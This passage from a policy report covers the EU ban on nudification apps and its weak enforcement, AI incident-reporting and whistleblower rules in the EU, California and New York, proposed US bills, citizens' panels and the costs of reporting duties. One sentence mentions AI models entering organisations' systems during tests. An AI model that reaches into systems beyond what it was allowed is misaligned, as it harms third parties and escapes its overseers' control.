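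Legislators moved quickly to ban nudification apps. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the ban wasn't in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. The Council, which represents the member states, added it in March 2026, and Parliament proposed an equivalent. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). That is about nine months after the Council proposed it, compared with five years between the first legal advice about Robodebt and the government's retreat.

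Enforcement has been weaker so far. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The tenth, which seemed to be gone, was governed by Estonian law. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras," said Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes.

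It is too early to call the ban a failure after a single afternoon. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but an anonymous site with no assets in Europe may have as little to fear from them as Clearview AI has from privacy fines. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are stopping such tools from spreading. Those companies have assets in Europe, so pressing them may work better. Stopping the tools still won't be easy. Bot Mutiny notes that WIRED found a network of more than 400 apps and domains that disguised sexual deepfake generators as everyday tools, such as pet photo apps.

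### What companies and employees must report

A regulator with the power to inspect software can learn far more than a voter or claimant, but it may act late. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years. The commission said Rite Aid had used it from 2012 to 2020, so the ban came three years after the practice ended. Regulators would act sooner if they heard about faults sooner, which is the main argument for incident reporting and protecting whistleblowers.

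In the EU, providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the duties on general-purpose models have been in force since August 2025 and that the start date for the office's enforcement powers is still 2 August 2026. The AI Act lets the office demand information, evaluate a model, fine its provider and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it.

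Under a separate rule, Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident to a national authority, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. High-risk systems would include much of the AI that decides on benefits. A breach of laws that protect fundamental rights can count as a serious incident, so unlawful discrimination by a benefits model might qualify. But Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the EU has postponed the law's main high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear when the reporting duty will apply, as it is for the right to an explanation.

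EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees and contractors from retaliation, and the authority that receives a report must normally respond within three months. Such a deadline could have helped Sandra Palmen, the Dutch tax authority's legal adviser, with her 2017 memo. However, the law covers reports of legal breaches, and a caseworker may see a system doing serious harm without knowing whether the system is breaking the law.

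The US has no general federal law that requires AI developers to report incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A similar New York law, with a 72-hour reporting deadline, is due to take effect in January 2027.

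Neither state's law was written for a benefits system that wrongly takes $300 a month from each of 2,000 people. Their combined loss would be $7.2 million a year, which is serious for them but far short of California's definition of a catastrophe.

The proposals in Congress go further, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, describes three: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability could help organisations like those whose systems the models entered during tests. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would protect employees who report AI dangers.

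Reporting duties work only if the company notices the incident and accepts that its system caused it. MiDAS could have run for months without triggering a report, because the agency believed the system's fraud findings were correct. Whistleblowers can fill this gap because they often know what the organisation intended as well as what the software did. But they risk their careers, and insiders' warnings about Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits system changed nothing for years.

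### Organised users and citizens' panels

Even when many people know about a fault, each may wait for someone else to protest, because a successful campaign benefits everyone, including those who took no part. Hirschman pointed out in a 1974 article that people who wait in this way can look apathetic when they care a good deal.

He also thought protest could become rewarding in itself when the public interest was at stake. Buyers who would quietly reject an ugly car would speak up about an unsafe one. This suggests that a fault that endangers strangers may produce more voice than one that only annoys subscribers, if people know about it.

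Organising is easier for people who already live or work together. When a landlord planned to install face recognition at Atlantic Plaza Towers, an apartment complex in Brooklyn, the tenants worked with a legal group and protested outside. The landlord dropped the plan in 2019. The plan would have affected all the tenants at once, and Schoppa expects people to organise against this kind of shared loss.

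A well-organised public can also push for wider use of a harmful system. Johnson and colleagues note that US police unions lobbied against bans on face recognition, and that 60% of Indians in one survey supported using it to identify protesters. If the people a system harms are few or unpopular, a public campaign may help the system's supporters.

The organisers of a citizens' panel choose members to reflect the whole population, so the panel doesn't rely on the loudest voices. AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), by Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, describes how the government dealt with AI-generated scam advertisements in 2024. It sent 200,000 text messages at random asking citizens what to do, and 447 people then discussed the question in groups of ten. Within months, new laws had unanimous support in parliament. Tang writes that the advertisements were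 gone by 2025. However, Tang is a leading advocate of this approach, and the laws were probably the main reason the advertisements disappeared.

Panels are better at deciding what a system should do than at finding what it does wrong. If a fault affected 1% of the population, a representative panel of 447 would include four or five people who had experienced it, and they might not know they had. A panel also has no power of its own. Taiwan's panel got results because parliament acted. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to Smart Check, but the city went ahead with the pilot.

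### The case against heavier duties

All these duties cost money, which is hardest on small companies. Suppose monitoring a system and reporting its incidents costs any provider $1 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.01% for one that earns $10 billion. The large company might welcome the rule, since it would drive out smaller rivals. The rule would then strengthen voice but weaken exit, because dissatisfied customers would have fewer providers to switch to.

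Broad reporting duties can also make serious cases harder to find. Suppose a regulator has the staff to investigate 500 reports a year. Under a narrow rule it receives 400, of which 100 are serious, and it finds them all. Under a broad rule it receives 10,000, of which 200 are serious. If it picked 500 at random, it would expect to find ten. Companies that fear fines will tend to report everything, and AI makes long reports easy to write. Sorting the reports well would help, but the regulator would need to know how to recognize a serious one.

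Organised groups may capture the process as well. A trade association with lawyers can submit a well-documented complaint every week, while scattered claimants submit none. A regulator that prioritised the best-documented complaints would mostly serve people who already had other ways to be heard.

These are good reasons to design duties carefully, and cost is a strong argument against treating every provider alike. Exempting all small companies would still be a mistake, because a supplier with 20 employees might sell the software that decides a whole country's disability payments. Duties could instead depend on how many people a system affects and whether they can refuse it. For a benefits system, public notice before launch and a yearly check of randomly chosen decisions would cost little compared with repaying hundreds of millions of dollars later.

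No channel is strong on all six conditions for correction. Testers and whistleblowers are good at finding faults but can't force anyone to fix them. Courts and legislatures can force a change, but usually only after someone else has found the fault. The Oregon pilot ended after a reporter, a senator and the department had each done a different part of the work. The scores below are rough judgements and assume the organisation is subject to the country's law.

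| Channel | Fault noticed | Someone acts | Reaches the organisation | Shows what is wrong | Costly to ignore | System changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class actions and test cases | Weak | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Regulators that can inspect and stop a system | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Incident reporting | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak |
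| Whistleblowers | Strong | Weak | Partial | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Outside testing | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Journalism | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Elected bodies | Weak | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Organised users | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Citizens' panels | Weak | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak |
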